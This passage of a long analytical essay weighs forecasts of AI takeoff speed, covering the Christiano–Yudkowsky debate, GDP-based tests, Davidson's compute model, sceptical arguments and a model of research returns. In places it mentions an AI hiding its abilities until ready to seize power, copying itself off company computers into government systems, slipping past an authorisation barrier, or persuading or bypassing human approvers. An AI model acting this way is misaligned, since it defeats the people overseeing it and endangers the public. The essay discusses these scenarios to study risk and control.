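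On this view, a "slow" takeoff means more disruption sooner. Christiano expected the last years before superintelligence to be chaotic, whereas someone who expects a fast takeoff can imagine them as fairly ordinary, because they don't expect weaker systems to do much. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large effects to arrive later than he does. A slow takeoff means disruption starts longer before superintelligence arrives, but not necessarily at an earlier date.

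Christiano's argument for gradual takeoff is mostly economic. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could probably have raised half as much to train an AI that would transform several industries, and then collected six months of extraordinary profits. Investors have a strong incentive to look for such opportunities, so they should fund intermediate systems before the most powerful one is built. The same reasoning applies to self-improvement, because people will already be using weaker systems to improve AI.

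The hardest case for him is the difference between chimpanzees and humans, because a modest change to the brain greatly expanded what the species could do. He answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so it had left easy gains unused. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales leap when it hires salespeople, but few companies would make that mistake. AI developers want their systems to be useful, so they should find the easy gains early.

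Yudkowsky replied that humans still show what is possible. Evolution selected their ancestors for things like chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also design nuclear power stations. AI researchers might come across something equally general while working on something narrower. Given Christiano's answer, the human case doesn't seem to support a strong prediction about AI. A jump is still possible, because developers optimise what they can measure and sell, and an important ability might be neither measurable nor saleable.

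### The four-year test

To make the disagreement testable, Christiano predicted that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected a complete eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. Output growing at a steady annual rate g doubles in n years when (1 + g)ⁿ = 2, which gives the following rates.

| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
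|---|---|
| 25 years, roughly the present pace | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The word "complete" is essential because it means the four-year period has to end before the one-year period begins. If output doubles during one year, it has usually also doubled over the four years that end at the same moment, so almost any explosion would pass a test that let the two periods overlap.

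Suppose output grows by 3% a year for four years and then by 100% in the fifth. It has grown by only 13% before the fifth year, so Christiano would call the takeoff fast. If it instead grows by 10%, 15%, 25% and 40% in the first four years, it has already more than doubled before the fifth, and he would call the takeoff slow. The slow case is still frightening. People get about four years of obviously abnormal growth in which to respond.

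The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo looked for times in history when world output doubled over some period without having first doubled over a period four times as long. The 300 years after 1300 came close to qualifying, because output doubled in that time and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. But it had doubled within the 1,200 years up to 1200 and then declined, so part of the growth after 1300 may have been recovery. Yudkowsky raised the same difficulty over a shorter period when he and Christiano discussed a possible bet on 10% annual growth, since measured output can rise quickly as an economy recovers from a pandemic.

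Christiano was not very confident that the world would pass his test. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Forecasters on Metaculus were about as confident as he was, giving his prediction 69%, down about four points after his debate with Yudkowsky. One chance in three is a lot for an outcome that would leave people so little time, so Christiano, the best-known defender of a slow takeoff, also thinks people should prepare for a fast one.

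### What Yudkowsky and Christiano disputed in 2021

Yudkowsky went through the essay in September 2021, and he and Christiano then argued about it over several days. Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse machine always comes first, but argued that a machine with 95% of the necessary technology might have much less than 10% of the effect. He pointed out that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% more slowly, and that nobody had a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used most of the same ideas and carried a tenth of the transactions.

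He also thought that law and bureaucracy would keep weaker AI out of the economy. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and then had to wait for permission to sell it. An AI that designs better houses adds little where the law prevents people from building houses. He therefore expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI that could ignore the rules killed everyone. An AI that planned to seize power might also hide its abilities until it was ready, so they would not show up in economic statistics.

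Christiano answered that he expected growth to start with computer chips, data centres, solar panels, robots and the factories that make them, rather than with housing or medicine. He guessed that by the time AI took over the work of improving AI, computer hardware and software would account for 10% to 20% of GDP. Yudkowsky agreed that growth of this kind would be significant. He said that if the production of computing capacity started at 2.5% of world output and quadrupled, this would start to look like part of an explosion, even though total output would rise by less than 10%.

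Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Yudkowsky saw it as the kind of jump that gradualists keep failing to expect. Christiano tried to measure the jump, and estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. AlphaGo's successor was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which at that rate is 16 years of progress in about five. After allowing for better hardware and some inflation in the ratings, Christiano judged that DeepMind had put Go about ten years ahead of schedule, up from his first guess of five.

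By Grace's measure, that is a discontinuity of about ten years. Christiano attributed it to a lack of earlier investment. Individuals and small teams had written most Go programs, so a large company could improve on them very quickly. He did not expect a similar jump in a field where many companies were already spending all they could.

Yudkowsky replied that this assumes everybody already knows which line of research leads to powerful AI. Companies might spend a trillion dollars on AI in general while a small team spent a billion on the method that mattered. The atomic bomb partly supports his view. Christiano considered a case like it the outer limit of what was plausible for AI, and noted that the Manhattan Project accounted for only a couple of percent of munitions spending. Since 2021 the leading AI companies have mostly built similar systems and followed one another closely, as Christiano's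 account would suggest, though a better method could still come from elsewhere.

Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement about timing was narrower than their general statements suggest. They agreed that an AI able to go from its starting level to superintelligence in two hours would come after one that needed two years, but disagreed about how long after. Christiano guessed that the time needed might halve each year. At that rate, the time needed would take about 13 years to fall from two years to two hours, so the slower system would have reached superintelligence long before anyone could build the faster one. Yudkowsky thought there might instead be a sharp threshold, as in his comparison with a nuclear pile.

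In Christiano's most extreme scenario, AI output doubles once a year until AI takes over from human researchers. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's early model of a runaway, so all the remaining doublings fit within a single year. Christiano thought this unlikely, mainly because people and AI working together should outperform AI alone for some time, and because earlier systems should already have affected the physical economy. But the scenario ends much as Yudkowsky's does, even though it contains no jump.

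Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding predictions to test. As Astral Codex Ten observes, steady growth for ever and steady growth until everyone suddenly dies look the same until the end. They eventually bet on how soon an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with Yudkowsky giving an early win the higher probability. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result slightly favours Yudkowsky's view, though it is evidence about how fast AI improves and not about whether it improves in jumps.

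### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson tried to replace these comparisons with a calculation. In his model, an AI's ability depends on effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. The length of takeoff depends on how much more effective compute is needed to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of it, and on how fast effective compute grows in the meantime. This growth speeds up because companies spend more as AI becomes more valuable, and because AI helps design chips and algorithms.

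Suppose the more capable AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the less capable one. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, the transition takes four years. If AI's help raises the growth to a hundredfold each year, it takes two. If the more capable AI needs only 100 times as much, the faster rate gets there in one year, and even then effective compute grows without a sudden jump.

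Davidson's estimate of about three years, and his 15% chance of less than one, came from this model. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* he also put the chance of less than five years at about 60%, even if progress stayed continuous. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year, unless people chose to slow down, as he thought they should. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this fast but continuous progress to Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though each point is only slightly higher than the one a millimetre away.

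The last step in Davidson's forecast, from human-level to superhuman AI in under a year, would be a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale of slow, moderate and fast. The gradual forecast therefore overlaps with the speeds Bostrom considered, and a takeoff described as gradual may still leave little time.

The model was an advance on arguing about whether AI is more like Bitcoin or the steam engine, because a critic can say which input is wrong. But the inputs were still largely guesses, and nobody had measured how much more effective compute the second system would need. It has also proved hard to identify when Davidson's three years began. AI has become very good at some parts of many jobs but remains unreliable at others, so reasonable people can disagree about whether it could readily do 20% of cognitive work. In 2025 Davidson and Daniel Eth examined the part of the loop in which AI improves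 its own software.

### What world output can miss

Christiano chose world output as his measure because he thought it was a good indicator of other large effects, including military advantages. Kokotajlo disagrees and argues that what matters is the point of no return, after which people can do little to change the outcome. He thinks this point will probably come before growth accelerates, though it could come well after.

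Humans could lose control of AI before economic growth accelerates. Suppose a company's AI copies itself to computers outside the company in March, and by June it has gained access to a government's communications. Neither event adds to output. Growth might follow only years later, after people or AIs have built the factories. Software that no one sells can also provide a military advantage. Output is therefore a useful indicator only if the economy responds to powerful AI before power shifts.

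Falling prices can also make measured output a poor guide to how powerful AI is. Suppose people buy a fixed basket of goods for $100, and AI makes half of the basket ten times cheaper. The basket then costs $55, so $100 buys about 1.8 times as much. If AI makes that half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50, and $100 buys about twice as much. Measured output differs little between the two cases, although the AI in the second is presumably far more powerful. Real statistics also reflect changes in what people buy, but the goods that AI can't make cheaper would still limit measured output.

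Christiano offered to predict gradual change in other measures, such as how much money AI earns, how many jobs it does, or its scores on any existing test. Yudkowsky answered that smooth measures don't show when the important abilities will appear. For example, an AI's score for predicting text might improve by one point each year, yet the AI might be useless after twenty years and able to take over the world after twenty-one. Someone looking back would see a straight line, but nobody could have known in advance which point on it mattered.

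This is a fair objection to any single measure, but it is less convincing against all of them together. If AI is earning a great deal of money, doing many people's work and speeding up research, its makers have plenty of warning that it is powerful, even if they can't predict its next ability. For Yudkowsky to be right, most of these signs would have to be absent or misleading just before the end.

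### Theorems without growth

By late 2026 AI had proved famous theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but its effect on the economy was still small. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, and that the data centres and the accompanying boom in share prices had together raised it by about 0.6%.

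The estimate is low mainly because of imports. Spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Furman counted only the 1.3% of GDP that was above the earlier trend, and assumed that three-quarters of it went on imports, which don't add to American output. He then put the extra spending into the Federal Reserve's main economic model, in which higher interest rates also reduce other investment.

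The 0.3% leaves out any gain in productivity from using AI, so it does not measure how useful AI is. Furman believes this gain is beginning but calls it "debatable and not large". The 0.3% may also be somewhat low even for what it covers. In *What If?*, Furman warns that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses, partly because economists estimated it using data from calm periods.

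World output fits Christiano's test better, and it includes the chips that America imports. But the United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so the extra spending comes to about a third of 1% of it, even if that spending displaced nothing else. The direct evidence on productivity is similar. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI's effects on productivity and the labour market appear small so far, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They did most of the analysis in June, before some of the year's most impressive results.

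Yudkowsky can reasonably say that he expected something like this. In 2021 he thought AI could become very capable while output stayed on its usual path, and anyone who had watched only GDP since then would have missed most of what AI learned to do. Kokotajlo's criticism of GDP as a measure looks better too. But the GDP record isn't evidence for a sudden explosion over the alternatives, because one would also expect it if AI took decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did, or if its effects never became very large.

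Christiano can answer that takeoff in his sense has not started, so nobody knows whether it will be slow. Theorems also have little market value, and a system could surpass every mathematician without being able to run a factory, so mathematical ability may be a poor example of the broadly useful AI he had in mind. This defence is reasonable, but anyone who accepts it must also accept that AI can become superhuman at very difficult work without much wider effect. His slightly worse machine would then give less warning than he hoped.

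His prediction about investment has held up better. In 2021 he estimated that spending on AI research was about $10 billion a year and expected it to reach something more like trillions before AI took over its own development. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that the American buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, which is more, relative to the size of the economy, than the railways or the telecommunications boom cost. Carollo and colleagues also find that the companies that make AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

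Two of Christiano's more specific predictions from 2021 came out less well. He suggested that OpenAI's programming assistant Codex might quickly reach a value of under $10 million a year and then double annually, which would give at most about $320 million after five more years. Programming assistants now earn far more than that, though their revenue grew through a series of better products and not in one leap. He also expected competitors to erode Nvidia's lead in AI chips as the market grew, but Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world. Nvidia's case matters for the gradual view because it shows that huge investment by rivals doesn't always close a gap quickly.

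His guess about the composition of the economy is a more useful test than total output. Data centre investment is about 2.5% of American GDP and is projected to average 3.6% through 2032, well short of the 10% to 20% he had in mind, though his figure covered all computer hardware and software. If AI takes over its own improvement while the industry is still near its present size, he will have been wrong about the years before takeoff, even if growth accelerates afterwards.

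Each year of ordinary growth also makes it harder for an early explosion to pass the four-year test. Suppose world output grows by 3% in both 2025 and 2026, and first doubles within a single year in 2029. For that to count as a slow takeoff, output would have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028. Someone who thinks an explosion that early is likely should therefore expect it to be fast by Christiano's measure, unless they also expect the economy to start accelerating almost immediately.

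## The case against any intelligence explosion

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much warning people would get, but both expected AI to speed up its own development enormously. Sceptics raise two independent objections, which often get mixed together. Some argue that machine intelligence will not grow explosively. Others argue that even if it did, the world outside the data centres would change slowly.

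### The proportionality premise

Chalmers's step from AI+ to AI++ relies on his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the machines will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. Chalmers offers 100 times the human level as one possible threshold for superintelligence. The thesis has to hold for only one kind of machine that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach the threshold.

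The thesis fails if returns diminish. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain and then a 2.5% gain. How far such a series gets depends on how quickly the gains shrink:

| Size of each gain compared with the one before | Result, starting from a gain of 10% |
|---|---|
| 100% | Passes 100 times after 49 generations and keeps growing |
| 98% | Passes 100 times after about 144 generations and levels off at about 130 times |
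| 95% | Levels off at about 7 times |
| 50% (Chalmers's example) | Levels off at about 1.2 times |

Returns can therefore diminish slightly and still lead to superintelligence, but if they diminish a little faster, the machines never get close. Nobody can measure intelligence precisely enough to tell 98% from 95% in advance. This counts against both Good's "unquestionably" and any certainty that diminishing returns would prevent an explosion.

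Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic scale, where repeated doublings appear as equal steps. So he restricts it to scales that match people's ordinary sense of how much more intelligent one thing is than another. He also restates the argument without relying on general intelligence. This version requires some ability, perhaps programming, that lets a system create successors with more of it. Increasing that ability must also increase others that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, because an explosion in programming ability alone would matter much less.

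Chalmers defends the thesis by pointing out that Turing had only a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that the example comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that returns stay high after many generations. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at designing machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing computers. Both criticisms seem right.

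In his reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it. He also described a parody of Good's argument that a teacher in one of his audiences had suggested. In the parody, a "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher could train even better teachers, so there should be a "teaching explosion". Presumably, pupils' brains limit how much they can gain from better teaching, which prevents such an explosion. AI designers may escape that limit, since they can change the brain as well as the lessons, but the parody shows that the form of Good's argument does not guarantee its conclusion.

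Chalmers thought that speed and numbers might produce something close to superintelligence even if machines could not become much cleverer than people. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thought the most likely of his possible defeaters was a decision by people or machines not to build successors.

### Thorstad's objections to fast growth

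Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines can have general intelligence and may come close to the human level. He rejects only the hypothesis that their intelligence will then grow faster and faster until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even exponential growth may be too slow for this, since a thousandfold increase at 2% a year takes almost 350 years.

He also warns against assuming that rapid growth will last. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues published a model in which the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed with a little over 8 billion people alive, and population growth has been slowing for decades.

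Thorstad asks for extraordinary evidence of sustained explosive growth because such growth would be extraordinary. This is a fair demand of anyone who says an explosion is probable. But the hypothesis he disputes is stronger than the control problem requires. If AI did ten years' worth of research in one year and then slowed down, he would be right that no singularity had occurred, but people would still have had only a year to understand what they had built.

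Thorstad's most important objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish to catch go first. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty to less than one. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% while growth in crop yields fell by 15%, so each dollar bought roughly half as much growth. Moore's law, the doubling of computer hardware's capacity about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 even though the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that artificial researchers would face the same decline, because the problems themselves get harder regardless of who works on them.

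The drug figures partly reflect stricter trials, but the general pattern is too common to dismiss. But the chip figures are better evidence for the other side than Thorstad suggests. Chip makers had to increase their research effort about eighteenfold, or just over four doublings, to offset an eighteenfold fall in productivity. In the same 43 years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. If chips could have done the research, and twice the capacity had meant twice the research, progress would have accelerated even as the problems got harder. Chips could not do this, and extra computing power may add proportionately much less research. Still, the example shows that falling productivity does not rule out an explosion, which depends mainly on whether each improvement adds more to research effort than the next one requires.

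Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks starts from the fact that if nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the other tenth stays as slow as before, the whole computation becomes only ten times faster. AI research may have many such slow parts, including mining, building factories and generating electricity. The objection is strong against a takeoff of hours or days but weaker against one of a year or two, because a tenfold increase in speed would be enormous and researchers often find ways to need less of whatever is slowing them down.

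Growth also faces physical and financial limits. Thorstad notes that the best chips use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, that chips overheat if they receive too much power, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Growth must end somewhere, but not necessarily near the human level. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the limit. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows intelligence to use far less power than present AI does. Better algorithms can also improve AI without smaller transistors.

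Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

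This contrast depends partly on the choice of scale. Ratings in chess and Go are logarithmic, and each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. So if a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Thorstad invites his critics to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. One candidate is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR, an independent evaluator of AI, found in 2025 that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

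Slow progress on an underlying measure can also produce dramatic changes in what a system can do. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, notes that in 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By the autumn of 2026, a model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Intelligence probably doesn't increase in proportion to computing power, and these examples don't prove that it does. But an intelligence explosion doesn't require that relationship if algorithms also improve quickly.

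A newer objection is that AI might become superhuman at AI research without becoming superhuman at much else. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) disputes that general superintelligence would arrive soon after AI research is automated. A system needs problems to practise on, and for many skills these come only from slow, expensive work in the real world. This is a modern version of Chalmers's worry that one ability might grow explosively without bringing others with it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the optimists' answer that AI would soon generate its own data and practice environments.

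Patel, a podcaster who expects superintelligence by 2030, defends this answer in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He and a student compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. But the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial text, and AI might learn to do that work as well. Patel also argues that learning methods tend to be general. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to translate text, but it also turned out to be good at writing and generating images.

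These are good reasons to expect some progress to spread from AI research to other abilities, but the spread may still be very uneven. Patel himself says that the latest models can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job.

### Looking for an explosion in the data

Other sceptics rely on the record of AI progress. El Louadi (2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that in the sixty years since Good's paper there had been "exactly zero" examples of the process it described. His main evidence is a graph in which AI models' loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, falls steadily from 2012 to 2025 without accelerating.

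The graph can't support this conclusion because El Louadi calculated the line from the growth of computing power and a formula that other researchers published in 2020, rather than plotting measured losses. Better algorithms therefore could not have made the line fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR later calculated from OpenAI's records that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Another of El Louadi's graphs compares rising research spending with annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI. The gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

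The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam made a much better case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, and he expects progress to be extremely rapid compared with almost any other technology. But he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure works like the multiplication factor k in Yudkowsky's atomic pile, k is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and every 100 improvements that people make would lead to only about 11 to 25 more.

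In a follow-up post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) reports that the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) OpenAI used per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. On average, each doubling in AI use went with about 7% more experiments. Naam also reports that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their scores on coding tests had suggested.

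The OpenAI figures are good evidence of a bottleneck. The bottleneck is probably the supply of chips, which limits the number of experiments no matter how much text AI writes. But the figures do not show how much the researchers learned from each experiment. An AI that chose better experiments could speed up research without running more of them.

In the follow-up post, Naam argues that large numbers of AI agents working in parallel would not solve this problem. More agents often finish a task sooner, but he finds that adding them brings rapidly diminishing gains in how hard a problem the group can solve. His introduction mentions an example that seems to count against him, the solution of the Navier-Stokes problem in mathematics, which many people attribute to a large swarm of OpenAI's agents. He could reply that the swarm only saved time, and nobody seems to have checked whether a few agents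 would have found the proof eventually. But saving time in AI research is much of what an intelligence explosion requires.

Naam also wrote in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. By November there was evidence of at least some acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is suspicious of this estimate because Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before its public share offering and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. But some sceptics agree that progress has sped up. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found an acceleration,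 but that each unit of progress now costs more and they doubt that an explosion is close.

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress, so these findings don't refute Naam's main estimate. He said he could be wrong and that better data might change his conclusion. His estimate describes the loop in the summer of 2026, and is weak evidence of how strong the loop will be when AI can do a whole research project without help.

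### Why fast growth might have slow effects

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more concerned with what happens after a capability exists. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world a great deal. They offer "normal technology" as a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

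Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a method from the development of useful products and the spread of those products through society. In a set of slides, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Language models came first, then code editors that use them, and then individuals began to make simple apps for themselves. People may eventually reorganise their habits around software they make for their own needs. Each stage takes its own time, and success at an early stage may be weak evidence of success at later ones. A model that passes a law exam, for example, may still be unable to do a lawyer's job. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays, lasting decades, in areas where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine.

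This is a persuasive account of why AI could prove famous theorems while adding little to economic output. It is a much weaker argument against fast growth in intelligence, because AI companies can use their own systems as soon as those systems work, without approval from a hospital or regulator. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI, but that full self-improvement has not arrived and is "not inevitable". According to Salvaggio, Anthropic claimed in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company was adopting.

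The comparison with electricity may also fail later. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Factory owners had to work out how to redesign their factories around electric motors. A sufficiently capable AI could work out how to fit itself into a business, so the later stages of adoption might go faster than the early ones.

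Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that power depends on much more than intelligence. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but their knowledge, tools and institutions allow them to change the planet's climate. If so, people who use AI as a tool will become more powerful along with it, and a very intelligent system without resources or permission to act may achieve little. This is a good answer to the idea that intelligence alone produces power, but it is less reassuring if people give AI systems those resources and permissions, which they have commercial reasons to do.

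In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) tries to calculate how much intelligence helps when a system has to learn from experiments. In his simulation, an agent repeatedly chooses a hypothesis to test. An ordinary agent picks the best available hypothesis 10% of the time and otherwise guesses at random, while a superintelligent one picks the best 90% of the time. The superintelligent agent can therefore make discoveries at most nine times as fast, and less if many of the random guesses are good. When each test took 100 times as long, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish, up from 9.4.

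Luuk's limit follows largely from his assumptions. His agents run one test at a time, and greater intelligence does not help them design quicker tests or tests that settle several questions at once. A real superintelligence could presumably do both. But it would still have to wait for cells to grow and metal to wear out, so the simulation supports More's 1998 prediction that fast minds would have to wait for slow experiments.

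Luuk says this protection is weakest for purely digital work. A program can test a change to its own code or a way into another computer without waiting for anything physical. He also describes a case that requires no new knowledge, because a dangerous system such as an automated weapon already exists and only a narrow authorisation barrier protects it. An AI that got through the barrier could do great harm at once, even if its intelligence had grown slowly for years.

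### Control without an explosion

If Thorstad is right, one familiar reason for worrying about AI becomes much weaker. He says the idea of an intelligence explosion helped shift charitable money from global health to preventing disasters from self-improving AI. Donors who gave because they expected a sudden explosion would have reason to reconsider. But Carlsmith's argument for the danger does not depend on an explosion, and Noah Smith, in his introduction to Naam's post, expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" whether or not one happens in 2027.

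With slower growth, people could learn from the failures of many intermediate systems. They would not have to solve the whole control problem in advance, which Yudkowsky thought a seed AI would require. They would still need to solve it eventually, and a system that improved over fifteen years could become just as hard to correct as one that improved over a weekend.

If growth is fast but its effects are slow, control depends less on giving a machine perfect goals and more on limiting what it can do. Luuk recommends restricting AI systems' permissions and keeping dangerous knowledge from them. When he added compulsory approvals at ten points in a purely digital version of his simulation, the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The approvals delayed both agents equally, but the delay was a much larger share of the faster agent's total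 time. The approvals would not work if the agent could persuade or bypass the people giving them, the possibility that worried Good and Vinge.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make society resilient, so that it can withstand and recover from accidents and misuse. They also want governments to reduce uncertainty about where AI is going. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they think drastic measures meant for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be normal. For example, a government that allowed only a few companies to build advanced AI would give those companies great power and leave everyone dependent on their security. That danger is real, but if AI is not normal, a society that counted on recovering from its first serious failure might not get the chance. Measures that help in both cases, such as better security and limits on what AI systems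 can do without approval, are easier to defend than a policy that depends on one forecast.

The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is also partly a choice. AI spreads slowly through medicine because doctors and regulators insist on trials, and it would spread faster if they stopped. An army that requires a human decision before each attack may drop the requirement if its enemy gains an advantage by attacking without one. People can therefore rely on these delays to keep AI under control only as long as they are willing to accept them.

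## Does AI research speed itself up enough?

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to increase the machines' research ability by more than it increases the difficulty of the next improvement. Good assumed that this condition would hold, while Bostrom's equation is consistent with either outcome. A model from the economics of technological progress expresses the condition as a number.

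### A model of the loop

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful work it gets out of a fixed set of chips. Let C be the total research effort that has gone into the software so far. The model assumes that

A = C^r

where r is the returns to research. If r is 1, doubling the total effort doubles the software's efficiency. If r is 2, doubling the effort doubles the efficiency twice over. If r is 0.5, the effort has to double twice to double the efficiency once.

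While people do the research, C grows at a rate that depends on how many of them there are. Now suppose AI takes over all of it. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips, so research effort accumulates at the rate A:

dC/dt = A

With a starting value of C = 1, A is also 1. One unit of time is then how long the AI would need, at its starting efficiency, to match all the research that came before it.

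| Returns to research | First doubling of A | Second | Third | Efficiency over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | A = 1 + t/2, a straight line |
| r = 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | A = e^t, exponential |
| r = 2 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.15 | A = 1/(1 − t)², infinite at t = 1 |

When r is 0.5, Good's premise holds forever, since every version of the software builds a better one and there is no ceiling. But there is no explosion, because the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than the researchers' ability, as Thorstad expects. When r is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so an endless series of doublings takes only a finite time.

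No real software could become infinitely efficient. A chip performs a limited number of operations per second and any piece of work needs at least one, so efficiency has a maximum and r must eventually fall. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects efficiency to become infinite. The formula may still describe much of the path, just as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish until they run short of food. But something the model leaves out must slow progress before the date when the formula reaches infinity.

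Over a limited range, the threshold at r = 1 matters less than the table suggests. Suppose the first doubling after AI takes over takes one month. A thousandfold gain in efficiency, or about ten doublings, then takes just over six months if r is 1.2, ten months if r is 1, about 25 months if r is 0.8, and 85 years if r is 0.5. The model counts r = 0.8 as a fizzle, but few governments would be comfortable with a gain that large in two years.

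### Estimating the returns

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) used a model of this kind to ask whether software improvements alone could cause an intelligence explosion, without any new chips. They imagined AI that could run the whole development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing and refining the finished system. Companies could soon run orders of magnitude more of these AI researchers than there are leading human researchers, so progress would be fast from the start. Whether it then sped up further would depend on r.

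They estimated r from past data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. They used evidence from several areas of machine learning and computer science to measure efficiency, and the number of human researchers in the field to measure effort. They concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than the effort needed to sustain it, which would put r above 1. In that case, they wrote, the first fully automated system could lead to dramatically more advanced AI within months.

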